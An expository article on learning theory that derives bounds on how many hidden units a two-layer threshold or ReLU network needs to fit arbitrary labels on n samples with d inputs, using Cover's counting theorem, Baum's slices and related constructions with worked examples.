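# How Many Hidden Units a Two-Layer Classifier Needs: Bounds from Sample Count and Input Dimension

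## The network, the samples and the limits of a single hyperplane

A two-layer classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into two classes using one hidden layer of simple units. Its builder must choose the hidden width k, which is the number of hidden units. Before training, the builder knows the number of labelled samples, n, and the number of real-valued inputs that describe each sample, d. These two numbers give firm bounds on the k needed to reproduce arbitrary labels, but much weaker guidance on which k will predict best.

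Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the d inputs, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the result through a fixed function σ. The output unit takes a weighted sum of the k results and adds a bias of its own:

f(x) = b₀ + a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

Here x is the list of d inputs, and hidden unit j has d input weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight aⱼ. The predicted label is 1 when f(x) is positive and 0 otherwise. The oldest version of the network uses threshold units, for which σ is a step function that outputs 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise. ReLU units, now more common, pass a positive sum through unchanged and output 0 otherwise.

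Every hidden unit brings d input weights, one bias and one output weight, which makes d + 2 numbers. The output bias adds one more, so the parameter count is

W = k(d + 2) + 1

With 10 inputs, W is 12k + 1, or 121 parameters for 10 hidden units and 1,201 for 100. Fitting depends on how many different labellings these parameters can produce, and W only counts the parameters. Setting W equal to n, which gives a k of about 83 for 1,000 samples, is therefore not enough to determine how many hidden units are needed.

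### Fitting old labels and predicting new ones

A network memorises its training points if it gives each one its label, whatever the labels are, and generalises if it correctly labels new points from the same source. It can memorise and still generalise badly, even with one input and four samples.

Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let the true label be 1 when x is above 0.5. The training samples sit at 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so their labels are 0, 0, 1, 1. Now take a network with four threshold units,

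f(x) = −½ + [x > 0.59] − [x > 0.61] + [x > 0.89] − [x > 0.91]

where a bracket equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it does not. This f is positive only within 0.01 of the two training points with label 1. It gets all four training labels right. On new points spread evenly over the interval it is wrong 46% of the time, hardly better than always predicting 0. A single threshold at 0.45 also gets the four training labels right, and it is wrong 5% of the time.

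Four threshold units could have memorised those four points under any of the sixteen possible labellings, because labels can change at most three times along the line and each change requires one unit. The single threshold cannot match every labelling (it fails on 0, 1, 0, 1, for example), but it happens to suit the rule behind the actual labels.

### Dichotomies and general position

A dichotomy is one assignment of two labels to a set of points. A set of n points has 2ⁿ dichotomies if swapping the two labels counts as a new one, so 1,000 samples have about 10³⁰¹. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every dichotomy of the set, some choice of weights realises it. A network that can memorise its training set under any labelling therefore shatters it.

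A single threshold unit divides the input space with a hyperplane, the set where w·x + b = 0. The hyperplane is a point in one dimension, a line in two and a plane in three. Whether hyperplanes can shatter a set of points, meaning realise all its dichotomies, depends on how the points are arranged. Lines in the plane can realise all eight dichotomies of a triangle's corners, but if the three points are collinear, no line can separate the middle one from the other two.

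General position rules out such accidents. Points are in general position when no hyperplane contains more than d of them, so in the plane no three may share a line. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, observed that random points satisfy this with probability one as long as every hyperplane has probability zero. Measurements with continuous noise are usually in general position, but a large table of yes/no answers is not, nor is a data set in which one input is the sum of two others.

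Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that the assumption of general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, as real data tend to. Outside general position a hyperplane realises fewer dichotomies, so the count for general position is an upper bound. How far the actual count falls below it is still an open question.

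### Cover's count

For points in general position, the number of the 2ⁿ dichotomies that one hyperplane can realise depends only on n and d. The result is named after Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965, but Cover's 1964 report credits it to several earlier authors and traces their proof to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

C(n, d) denotes that number. When a new point p is added to n existing points, each dichotomy of the existing points that some hyperplane realises extends to one or two dichotomies of all n + 1 points. It extends to two if a hyperplane that realises it passes through p, because a tiny shift to either side gives p either label. If none passes through p, it extends to only one, because p lies on the same side of all of them. The weights that realise a dichotomy form a connected set, so moving from a hyperplane with p on one side to one with p on the other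 would mean crossing p.

So C(n + 1, d) equals C(n, d) plus the number of old dichotomies that a hyperplane through p can realise. That extra number is C(n, d − 1), because pinning a hyperplane to a point removes one degree of freedom. In the plane, a line pinned at p can only rotate, and as it turns it passes the other points one at a time, much as a sliding threshold passes points on a line. Hence

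C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, solves this by unrolling it. One application expresses C(n, d) through n − 1 points, with coefficients 1 and 1. A second gives 1, 2, 1 and a third 1, 3, 3, 1, which are the rows of Pascal's triangle. After n − 1 applications only terms of the form C(1, d − i) remain, and the coefficient of each is binom(n − 1, i), the number of ways to choose i things from n − 1. A single point has two dichotomies, so every such term equals 2 until i exceeds d, after which the terms vanish. The result is Cover's function-counting theorem:

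C(n, d) = 2 × [binom(n − 1, 0) + binom(n − 1, 1) + … + binom(n − 1, d)]

With one input the formula gives 2n, and Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, get the same figure by counting directly. A threshold can fall in any of the n − 1 gaps between the points, with either side labeled positive, which gives 2(n − 1) dichotomies. The other two give all the points the same label.

The theorem is often stated with a sum that stops at d − 1, because Cover's version is for hyperplanes through the origin. Adding a bias is equivalent to adding an input fixed at 1, which extends the sum to d.

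For fixed d, the count grows only like the d-th power of n, while 2ⁿ doubles with every sample. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) gives a geometric reason: for any split a hyperplane makes, some hyperplane through d of the samples makes the same split, apart from the labels of those d samples. The infinitely many hyperplanes therefore reduce to a finite list, with one entry for each choice of d samples. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, the list has C(n, d) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ entries, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

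### Four points in the plane

In the smallest interesting case, d = 2 and n = 4, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. There are 16 dichotomies, so a single line cannot separate the classes in the other two.

Four points at the corners of the unit square have sixteen dichotomies. Two give all corners the same label, eight single out one corner, and four separate one side of the square from the opposite side. A line can realise each of these fourteen. No line can realise the remaining two, which separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. One is XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives label 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and the other is XOR with the labels swapped.

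A single hyperplane cannot realise XOR. It would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the corners with one input on, and b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for the other two. Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, which contradicts the sum of the second pair, w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0.

If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. The labelings that no line can separate differ from those for a quadrilateral, but there are still exactly two.

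Two hidden threshold units are enough to repair XOR:

f(x) = −½ + [x₁ + x₂ > ½] − [x₁ + x₂ > 1½]

This is positive in the strip between two parallel lines, where the two corners with label 1 lie. The network has k = 2 and W = 2 × 4 + 1 = 9.

A third input would also help, but only if the four points are in general position, which in three dimensions means they are not coplanar. Hyperplanes can then realize all 16 dichotomies. Reed and Marks note that a hyperplane still cannot separate four coplanar points in an XOR arrangement, but that two well-separated clusters are easy to split however many points they hold. Neither example contradicts the theorem, because the points in the first are not in general position and the labels in the second are far from arbitrary.

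### Some set, almost every set, every set

The question of how many points this classifier can fit, whatever their labels, has three versions, and much confusion about network size comes from answering one version with a theorem about another. In the first, the classifier must fit every labelling of at least one set of n points, chosen to suit it. In the second, it must do this for almost every set of n points, meaning all but a collection that has probability zero when the points are drawn from a continuous distribution. In the third, it must do this for every set of n distinct points, with no exceptions.

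The classifier's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest n for which it passes the "some set" test. Its memory capacity is the largest n for which it passes the "almost every set" test.

Cover's formula settles both for a single hyperplane. When n is at most d + 1, the sum covers a whole row of Pascal's triangle and C(n, d) = 2ⁿ, so hyperplanes shatter every set in general position. At n = d + 2, the sum omits only the final 1 of the row. The formula doubles the sum, so hyperplanes cannot produce two of the 2ⁿ dichotomies, as with the four points in the plane. Sets outside general position allow even fewer dichotomies, so hyperplanes cannot shatter any set of d + 2 points.

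| The classifier must fit every labelling of | Largest n for one hyperplane | With d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| some set of n points (VC dimension) | d + 1 | 11 |
| almost every set of n points (memory capacity) | d + 1 | 11 |
| every set of n distinct points | 2 | 2 |

The 2 in the last row comes from three points in a row, which defeat a hyperplane in any dimension.

The first two questions have the same answer for a hyperplane, but their answers can differ for a network with hidden units. Kowalczyk, in *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks*, notes that even with two inputs and two hidden threshold units, two sets of the same size, both in general position, can have different numbers of realisable dichotomies. A network may therefore shatter one such set but not another.

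Such failures can also occur with random data. Sontag (1997), in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k − 1)/2 Parameters* (where k is the number of points, not hidden units), proved that for certain classes of smooth (analytic) functions with W parameters, there is always an open region of sets of 2W + 2 points that the class cannot shatter. Because the region is open, a set in it remains unshatterable after a small enough nudge to its points, so random data can fall in the region with positive probability.

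If a network's VC dimension is below 1,000, it therefore cannot fit every labelling of a given set of 1,000 samples, which is how VC bounds yield lower limits on width. But a VC dimension above 1,000 does not prove that the network can fit them all, because it guarantees this only for some set of 1,000 points, which may not be the given one.

### Where half the labellings fail

Fitting every labelling is a severe test. A gentler one asks what fraction of labellings a hyperplane can realise, or equivalently how likely it is to fit labels that come from coin tosses. Dividing C(n, d) by 2ⁿ gives

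fraction = [binom(n − 1, 0) + … + binom(n − 1, d)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

which is the probability of at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When n = 2(d + 1) there are 2d + 1 tosses. Either the heads number d or fewer or the tails do, never both, and by symmetry each case has probability one half. The fraction is therefore exactly one half at n = 2(d + 1), for every d. With two inputs that is 6 samples (32 dichotomies of 64), and with ten it is 22.

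Cover proposed this midpoint, two random patterns per adjustable weight, as the natural capacity of a threshold unit. It differs from the VC dimension because it does not require every dichotomy to be realisable. Häberle and Bölcskei define the capacity as the largest n at which at least half the dichotomies of almost every set of n points are realisable, and note that for general feature maps neither the capacity nor the VC dimension bounds the other.

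Cover also used coin tosses to show how abrupt the change around the midpoint is. Suppose random points with random labels arrive one at a time until no hyperplane fits them all. The number fitted before that happens has the same distribution as the number of tosses a fair coin needs to produce d + 1 heads. Its mean is 2(d + 1), and its standard deviation is the square root of that mean. For 10 inputs, the mean is 22 samples and the standard deviation is 4.7, or about 21% of the mean. For 1,000 inputs, the mean is 2,002 and the standard deviation is 45, or about 2%. Because the standard deviation grows more slowly than the mean, the curve plotted against n/(d + 1) approaches a step at 2 as d increases.

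Orhan reaches the same conclusion by replacing the binomial sum with a bell curve. With a bias included, the approximation depends on n and d only through (2(d + 1) − n)/√(2n). At d = 10, the exact fraction is 94% for 16 samples, 50% for 22 and 7% for 30.

The recursion also gives the chance that a fitted dichotomy leaves the label of a new point open. This happens exactly when some hyperplane that realises the dichotomy passes through the point. If all separable dichotomies are equally likely, the chance is C(n, d − 1)/C(n, d). With 10 inputs it is 100% for up to 10 samples, 66% at 22, and about 1% at 1,000. Below the midpoint, a perfect fit to the training data is weak evidence of a real pattern, because a hyperplane would probably have fitted random labels too. Even when the fit determines a new point's label, that label can be wrong. Cover did not account for the tendency of real classes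 to cluster, or for training methods that place the boundary midway between them.

That omission is the main complaint against this line of theory. The pattern-recognition site 37steps objects that Cover's and Vapnik's analyses treat all labellings as equally probable, which real labels never are, and concludes that the analyses are "almost of no use to pattern recognition". This is a strong criticism of error forecasts, because a real label is usually related to where its point lies. It matters much less for memorisation, where the question is whether a network can fit arbitrary labels.

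With 10 inputs, the midpoint, at which a hyperplane can realise half of all labellings, is 22 samples. For 1,000 samples, the fraction it can realise is about 5 × 10⁻²⁷⁸, so fitting arbitrary labels on a data set of this size requires hidden units.

The theorem also gives a crude estimate of how many hidden units are enough. Cover showed that the count holds for any family of surfaces that is linear in its adjustable weights. A two-layer network with a frozen hidden layer is such a family, because its output unit is a hyperplane in the k-dimensional space of hidden outputs. If those outputs are in general position, the network can fit every labelling of n samples when k + 1 ≥ n, so 999 hidden units are enough for 1,000 samples. But freezing the hidden layer leaves most of the parameters unused. A construction that Eric Baum published in 1988 also uses the hidden weights to fit the samples,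 and it requires only about one threshold unit for every d samples.

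## How many threshold units fit any labelling

The estimate of 999 hidden units for 1,000 samples assumed that the outputs of the frozen hidden layer were in general position. Huang and Huang (1991), in *Bounds on the Number of Hidden Neurons in Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved the same bound without this assumption. For any n distinct points, some hidden layer of n − 1 threshold units lets the output unit produce every labelling. The bound was already known in 1988, but their proof is simple enough to carry out by hand.

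### Removing one point at a time

The point farthest from the origin lies on the surface of a ball, centred at the origin, that contains all the points. The hyperplane tangent to the ball at that point touches the ball nowhere else, so shifting it slightly inward separates the farthest point from all the others. The shifted hyperplane is the boundary of the first hidden unit, which outputs 1 for the farthest point and 0 for the rest. Each later step removes the point just separated and repeats the construction on those that remain. After n − 1 steps there are n − 1 hidden units and one leftover point, which needs no unit.

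If the points are numbered in the order of their removal, unit j outputs 1 for point j and 0 for every later point. Its output for earlier points does not matter. The last point therefore activates no units, and f there equals the output bias b₀. Point n − 1 activates only unit n − 1, so f there equals b₀ + aₙ₋₁, which can take any value with a suitable choice of aₙ₋₁. Working backwards, each point adds one output weight that does not affect any later point, so that weight can be chosen to give the point its label. In matrix terms, the hidden outputs, with a column of ones for the bias, form a triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal. This matrix is invertible, so the equations for the output weights always have a solution.

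The corners of the unit square make a small example. The unit [x₁ + x₂ > 1½] separates (1, 1) from the other three corners, [x₁ > ½] then separates (1, 0) from the remaining two, and [x₂ > ½] separates (0, 1) from (0, 0). Suppose the labels are those of XOR, with f = 1 for label 1 and f = −1 for label 0. The corner (0, 0) fixes the bias at −1. The corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) each switch on one unit, which needs a weight of 2. At (1, 1) all three units are on, and bringing f down to −1 takes a weight of −4 on the remaining unit:

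f(x) = −1 − 4[x₁ + x₂ > 1½] + 2[x₁ > ½] + 2[x₂ > ½]

This network uses one more unit than the strip network for XOR, but its three hidden units work for all sixteen labellings of the corners because they were chosen without using the labels. Only the four output numbers change from one labelling to another. Huang and Huang note that the same hidden layer also fits arbitrary real-valued targets, and several outputs at once.

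Reed and Marks prove the same bound with a shorter argument. They project the points onto a line chosen so that no two land in the same place. They then place one threshold in each of the n − 1 gaps and set each output weight to the difference between the target values on either side. The hidden hyperplanes are all parallel, and f is a step function that varies in only one direction. Reed and Marks criticise the result because it takes as much storage as a nearest-neighbour classifier and probably generalises worse. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, the network has 999 hidden units and W = 11,989 parameters, or about 12 per label.

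Some sets of n samples need all n − 1 hidden units. One example is a set of samples on a straight line with alternating labels. Neighbouring samples have different labels, so at least one hidden unit must change its output between them, and every gap must contain the boundary of some unit. Each boundary is a hyperplane, which crosses the line at most once unless it contains the line, so the n − 1 gaps require n − 1 units, whatever the number of inputs. The smallest number of hidden units that is enough for every labelling of every set of n distinct points is n − 1.

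### Slicing off d points at a time

Collinear samples take more units to fit because each hyperplane can separate them at only one gap. When the samples are in general position, a hyperplane can pass through d of them at once, and Eric Baum's *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988) used this to reduce the number of units to about n/d. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the construction.

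Suppose label 1 is the rarer of the two. Choose any d samples with label 1 and pass a hyperplane u·x = c through them. General position guarantees that it misses every other sample. Two parallel threshold units, one just to each side of the hyperplane, enclose it in a slice:

s(x) = [u·x > c − τ] − [u·x > c + τ]

This equals 1 inside the slice and 0 outside. If τ is small enough, the slice contains only the d chosen samples. We repeat this with the next d samples with label 1 until none are left. The last slice may hold fewer than d, but its hyperplane can still avoid the other samples. We then add up the slices and set the output bias to −½. Each sample with label 1 lies in exactly one slice, so f = ½ there, and f = −½ at each sample with label 0. If label 0 is rarer, we slice off those samples instead and reverse the signs of the output weights and bias.

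The rarer label has at most half the samples. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, that is at most 500 samples, which fit in 50 slices and use 100 hidden units. This network has 1,201 parameters, compared with 11,989 for the 999-unit network. Bubeck and colleagues allow n/d + 3 units in general, because their networks have no output bias and the last slice may be partly empty.

The number of units needed depends on the size of the rarer class, so imbalanced labels need fewer. With 100 positives among the 1,000 samples, 10 slices and 20 units are enough.

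With one input, the slices are narrow intervals like those of the four-unit network in the previous section. In more dimensions, they are thin slabs that extend infinitely through the input space. Reed and Marks warn that a small change in the input to Baum's network can cause a large change in the output, so a perfect fit does not guarantee good generalisation.

The construction also depends on general position, which a table of yes/no answers lacks. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, adapted it to random samples whose inputs are all +1 or −1. They split the samples at random into groups of at most d(1 − 10/ln d) and slice off the samples with label 1 in each group. With high probability this works for any labelling if there are fewer than 2^(d/3) samples. Because every group may contain both labels, each needs its own slice, so the number of units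 approaches 2n/d as d grows, about twice Baum's figure. The proof assumes more than e¹⁰ (about 22,000) inputs, so it gives no guarantee for a table with 10 columns.

### A curve that needs n/d units

No construction can use appreciably fewer units and still work for every set in general position. Alltop (1991), in *Neuron Requirements for Classification*, proved this with points on the moment curve, which consists of the points (t, t², …, tᵈ) for all real t. In the plane it is a parabola. A hyperplane w·x + b = 0 meets the curve where

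w₁t + w₂t² + … + w_d tᵈ + b = 0

The left side is a polynomial of degree at most d, so it has at most d roots. A hyperplane therefore contains at most d points of the curve, so any samples on the curve are in general position. A hidden unit also changes its output at most d times along the curve.

Now place n samples on the curve and alternate their labels. As on the straight line, every gap between neighbours must contain the boundary of some hidden unit. There are n − 1 gaps, and k units can deal with at most kd of them, so

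k ≥ (n − 1)/d

For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, this is 99.9, which rounds up to 100. Baum's slices use exactly 100 units, so 100 is the smallest number of threshold units that can fit every labelling of every set of 1,000 points in general position.

Alltop also treated unequal classes. If the rarer label has r samples and each sits between two samples of the common label, the label changes 2r times along the curve, so fitting it takes at least 2r/d units. With 100 positives among 1,000 samples and d = 10, the bound is 20 units, which is again the number the slices use.

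The number of units in the slices and the lower bound from the curve never differ by more than one. Baum's abstract gives a slightly different number of units as sufficient, n/d rounded up, and describes this as "the smallest such net". For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs this is also 100, but it can be one too high when n − 1 is a multiple of d. With 10 inputs, it gives 2 units for 11 samples, although a single hyperplane shatters 11 points in general position. For 1,001 samples it gives 101, but the rarer label has at most 500 samples, so 50 slices and 100 units are enough.

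The same two results show that the network's memory capacity is kd + 1 for even k, or 1,001 samples for 100 units with 10 inputs. When k is even, k threshold units fit any labelling of any kd + 1 points in general position, but there are kd + 2 points on the moment curve with a labelling they cannot fit. Because those points are in general position, a small enough shift does not change which of their dichotomies are separable, so random data can also have a labelling that the units cannot fit. *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations* (2020) gives Baum's result in rounded form, as kd.

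Adding hidden layers would not make up for having too few first-layer units on the moment curve. If two samples produce the same first-layer outputs, every later layer also gives them the same outputs. Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks*, report that Baum proved a lower bound of this kind, n/d first-layer units, for threshold networks of any depth. They add that the samples in Baum's example are only about 1/n apart when the data are scaled to a maximum length of 1. For samples at least δ apart, they built deeper networks whose first layer needs only on the order of (log n)/δ units.

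### Whether every sample needs its own cell

Another way to estimate the width starts from the cells into which the k hidden hyperplanes divide the input space. Within a cell no hidden unit changes its output, so f is constant there. The largest possible number of cells is

P(k, d) = binom(k, 0) + binom(k, 1) + … + binom(k, d)

The argument is similar to the one behind Cover's count. When a new hyperplane is added to k existing ones, they cut it into at most P(k, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one old cell in two. Hence P(k + 1, d) = P(k, d) + P(k, d − 1), and the sum above solves this recurrence. In the plane, four lines make at most 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 cells. When k ≤ d, each new hyperplane can split every existing cell, so the maximum is 2ᵏ.

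Reed and Marks credit the formula to Makhoul, El-Jaroudi and Schwartz, who suggested using it to help choose the size of the first layer. Reed and Marks then use it to make a stronger claim, that a network must put each point in its own cell to realise an arbitrary dichotomy of n points, and so needs enough hidden units to make n cells.

Baum's slices can fit any labelling of samples in general position without giving each sample its own cell. For example, with 20 samples and 10 inputs, the rarer label has at most 10 samples, and a single slice between two parallel hyperplanes can hold all of them and no others. Two hidden units are therefore enough for every labelling. Two hyperplanes make at most four cells, and these parallel ones make only three, so some samples share a cell, but no cell contains both labels.

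The claim holds if the hidden layer is fixed before the labels are known, but not if the layer is trained on them. Two samples in the same cell always get the same label, so a fixed layer has to separate every pair to fit every labelling. Training adjusts the hidden weights to the labels, so the layer only has to separate samples with opposite labels.

A fixed hidden layer may not fit every labelling, even if it puts each sample in its own cell. The lines x₁ = ½ and x₂ = ½ put each corner of the unit square in its own cell, but the hidden outputs are the same four corners, so no output weights on those two units produce XOR. By Cover's theorem, a fixed hidden layer needs at least n − 1 units to fit every labelling of n samples, which is the number Huang and Huang use. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs in general position, fixing the hidden layer in advance raises the number of units needed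 from 100 to 999.

The two counts can differ in either direction. For 1,000 samples in general position they are:

| Inputs (d) | Fewest units that can make 1,000 cells | Units in Baum's slices, for any labelling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 500 |
| 5 | 11 | 200 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 6 |
| 500 | 10 | 2 |

Having enough cells is far from sufficient when there are few inputs, and it is unnecessary when there are 200, since six units can then fit any labelling of the 1,000 samples with at most 64 cells.

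Huang and Huang apply the cell count to a different task, where every sample needs its own output value, as when a network retrieves records from a database. Samples in the same cell get the same output, so P(k, d) must be at least n. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, this gives k ≥ 10.

That minimum is attainable only if the samples are arranged so that each can have its own cell. Three lines can divide the plane into seven cells, but only six are unbounded, because the seventh is the triangle enclosed by the lines. Huang and Huang proved that the number of samples at corners of the data's convex hull (the smallest convex shape containing all the samples) cannot exceed the number of unbounded cells. Seven samples at the corners of a convex heptagon therefore need a fourth line.

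Alltop worked out the worst case. With d inputs, a hyperplane can bisect d finite sets at once, by the ham sandwich theorem. With 10 inputs, four hyperplanes can divide 1,000 samples in general position into 16 groups, and each additional hyperplane can split ten of the groups, so 103 hyperplanes are always enough to isolate every sample. If the samples lie on the moment curve, at least 100 are necessary. The number needed to give 1,000 samples their own cells ranges from 10 to about 100, depending on where the samples lie. Alltop expected real applications to fall between these extremes.

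### Sixteen corners, four units

Samples that are not in general position can need far fewer than n − 1 units. Huang and Huang showed that four units are enough for all 16 corners of the four-dimensional hypercube, where each of the four inputs is zero or one. The general bound for 16 samples is 15 units. The corners are not in general position because eight lie on each face, twice as many as general position allows.

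Their method uses one hyperplane for each batch of up to d samples, where Baum's slice uses two. If a hyperplane passes through d samples in general position within it, a very slight tilt can put each sample on the side its label requires. The method works if the batches can be ordered so that each hyperplane has all the earlier batches on one side and all the later ones on the other. The network's output then switches between label 1 and label 0 at each successive hyperplane. For sets with such an ordering, the number of units is (n − 1)/d rounded up, which equals the lower bound from the moment curve.

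The hypercube nearly has this structure. Apart from (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), its corners lie on three parallel hyperplanes, with four corners where the inputs add up to 1, six where they add up to 2, and four where they add up to 3. One tilted hyperplane is enough for each group of four. The six are too many for one hyperplane, but they form two triangles, one with x₁ = 0 and the other with x₁ = 1, and each triangle takes one unit. That makes four units in all.

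### Finite samples and whole regions

All these bounds apply to a finite number of samples. Labelling every point of a region correctly is harder, and for some simple regions no number of hidden threshold units is enough.

The standard example is the four-quadrant pattern in the plane, with label 1 where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and label 0 where their signs differ. Suppose a network with k threshold units classifies this pattern correctly everywhere, except perhaps on the boundary lines. When a point crosses the vertical axis from left to right, away from the finitely many points where other hidden boundaries meet the axis, the only units that switch are those whose boundary is the axis itself. They switch in the same way at every height, so f always changes by the same amount, J. But J must be positive because the label goes from 0 to 1 above the origin, and negative because it goes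 from 1 to 0 below. This is a contradiction, so no finite k is enough.

Zwietering, Aarts and Wessels (1992) proved more generally, in *Exact Classification With Two-Layered Perceptrons*, that one hidden layer of threshold units cannot exactly classify a region if the label changes in one direction across part of a hyperplane and in the opposite direction across another part. The network can still approximate the region as closely as desired, but they expected the necessary width to grow without limit as the permitted error ε shrinks. For two such regions in the plane, the widths of the approximating networks they found grew like log(1/ε) and 1/ε.

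A second hidden layer removes the difficulty. Brightwell, Kenyon and Paugam-Moisy point out in *Multilayer neural networks* that two hidden layers are enough for any region bounded by finitely many hyperplanes. For the four quadrants, the first layer can test whether x₁ > 0 and whether x₂ > 0. In the second layer, one unit turns on when both tests succeed and another when both fail. The output is 1 if either unit is on.

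*Partitioning capabilities of two-layer neural networks* (Makhoul, El-Jaroudi and Schwartz, 1991) showed that one hidden layer can form a very large number of disconnected regions, although some early accounts had limited it to convex or at least connected ones. Reed and Marks give an example in which eight hidden units enclose a square ring. The network fails when there is a particular kind of inconsistency along a boundary, which is not always easy to spot. Brightwell and colleagues found patterns in which every boundary line is consistent on its own, but the requirements at several crossing points contradict one another when combined. They left open the problem of fully describing the regions that one hidden layer can classify.

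A network can still fit finitely many samples of the four-quadrant pattern. The contradiction arises only because the label must be right arbitrarily close to the axis, both above and below the origin. Finitely many samples always leave some space around the axes where the network can be wrong without misclassifying any of them. If 1,000 samples are in general position in the plane, 500 threshold units can fit them all, even if the labels are random.

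## ReLU and smooth hidden units

Threshold units are hard to train because a small change in their weights usually leaves their output unchanged. Most networks use units whose output varies continuously, such as ReLU units or units that apply the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), a smooth version of the threshold. Continuous units are also much better at fitting real-valued labels, where each of the n labels can be any real number and f must equal the label at every sample.

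A network that can fit any list of real labels can also fit any dichotomy, with 1 and −1 as the labels. The converse is false for threshold units. On a given data set of n points, k threshold units have only finitely many patterns of hidden outputs. For each pattern, only the k output weights and the output bias can vary, so the network's possible outputs lie in a subspace of at most k + 1 dimensions. Finitely many such subspaces cannot cover all lists of n real labels unless k + 1 ≥ n. Fitting any real labels on 1,000 points therefore takes 999 threshold units, however many inputs there are, while Baum's slices fit any binary labels on those points with 100 units when there are 10 inputs.

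### One unit per sample

Bubeck and colleagues use linear algebra to show that n hidden units are enough to produce any n outputs on n samples, for any σ that is not a polynomial. On these samples, a single hidden unit produces a column of n numbers, σ(w·x₁ + b) to σ(w·xₙ + b), and the output of a network with k hidden units is a weighted sum of k such columns. If the columns for all possible w and b did not span n-dimensional space, some fixed linear relation would hold among the n outputs of every network, however wide. But sufficiently wide networks with a non-polynomial σ can approximate any continuous function, including functions that break the relation. The columns therefore span the whole space, so we can choose n of them that also span it and use the n hidden units that produce them. If the network has an output bias, n − 1 units are enough, because the bias supplies a column of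 ones.

Polynomial activations are an exception. If σ is a cubic polynomial, then f is also at most cubic, whatever the width. A cubic polynomial in 10 inputs has 286 coefficients, so no number of cubic units can fit every labelling of 1,000 samples.

The linear algebra proves that suitable units exist but does not identify them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, a paper better known for its experiments with random labels, gave an explicit recipe for ReLU units. Write r(t) for the ReLU function. Choose a direction u in which the samples have n different projections u·x, and number the samples so that these projections, z₁ to zₙ, increase. Unit j outputs r(u·x − cⱼ), with the thresholds interleaved among the projections:

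c₁ < z₁ < c₂ < z₂ < … < cₙ < zₙ

The first unit is active on every sample, the second on every sample except the first, and the last only on the last sample. The hidden outputs again form a triangular matrix, so we can solve for the output weights one at a time, as in Huang and Huang's construction.

The corners of the unit square again make a small example. The projection z = x₁ + 2x₂ takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With 1 and −1 as the labels for XOR, one solution is

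f = −r(z + 1) + 3r(z) − 2r(z − 1) − 2r(z − 2)

Plotted against z, this joins the four labels with straight lines, and each output weight after the first is the change in slope at a bend. (The thresholds here coincide with the preceding samples, which does no harm.)

All the units share the same d input weights. With n biases and n output weights, the recipe needs only 2n + d numbers. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, that is 2,010, while a fully connected network with 1,000 hidden units has 12,001 parameters. The samples need only be distinct.

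For samples in arbitrary positions, a single hidden layer of ReLU units may still need nearly one unit per sample. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2019) proved in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* that k units fail on some data set whenever k + 2 < n. One such data set has n samples on a line with alternating labels. Along the line, f has at most k bends and so at most k + 1 straight pieces, each of which can change sign once. The labels change n − 1 times, so the network needs at least n − 2 units, or 998 for 1,000 samples. Yun and colleagues also proved that two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units each can fit any real labels on any 1,000 distinct samples.

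### A linear function inside a slice

Bubeck and colleagues adapted Baum's slices to ReLU units and real labels, for samples in general position. Baum's slice adds the same amount to f at all d samples it contains, so it can't fit labels that differ, such as 3, −2 and 0.7. The ReLU version adds a linear function v·x inside the slice and nothing at the samples outside it.

The first ingredient is a pair of ReLU units with almost the same input weights:

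g(x) = [r((u + δv)·x − c) − r(u·x − c)] / δ

If δ is small enough, both units are off at samples where u·x is below c, so g = 0 there. Both are on where u·x is above c, so the terms u·x − c cancel, leaving δv·x, and dividing by δ gives v·x. The pair therefore acts like a linear function that a threshold unit switches on and off. At every sample, δ|v·x| must be smaller than |u·x − c| so that the change in the input weights never turns a unit on or off. With finitely many samples, some δ always satisfies this.

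Next, as Baum did, we pass a hyperplane u·x = c through d samples and no others. We then take one pair of units with its threshold at c − τ and subtract a second pair with its threshold at c + τ. For small τ, the four units together give v·x at the d chosen samples and 0 at all the others.

It remains to choose v so that v·x equals the right label at each of the d samples. This is a system of d linear equations in the d components of v. In the plane, the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 passes through (1, 0) and (0, 1). If their labels are 3 and −2, then v = (3, −2), and taking τ = ½ and δ = 0.1 gives

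f = 10 × [r(1.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ − ½) − r(x₁ + x₂ − ½) − r(1.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1½) + r(x₁ + x₂ − 1½)]

This equals 3 at (1, 0), −2 at (0, 1) and 0 at the other two corners of the square.

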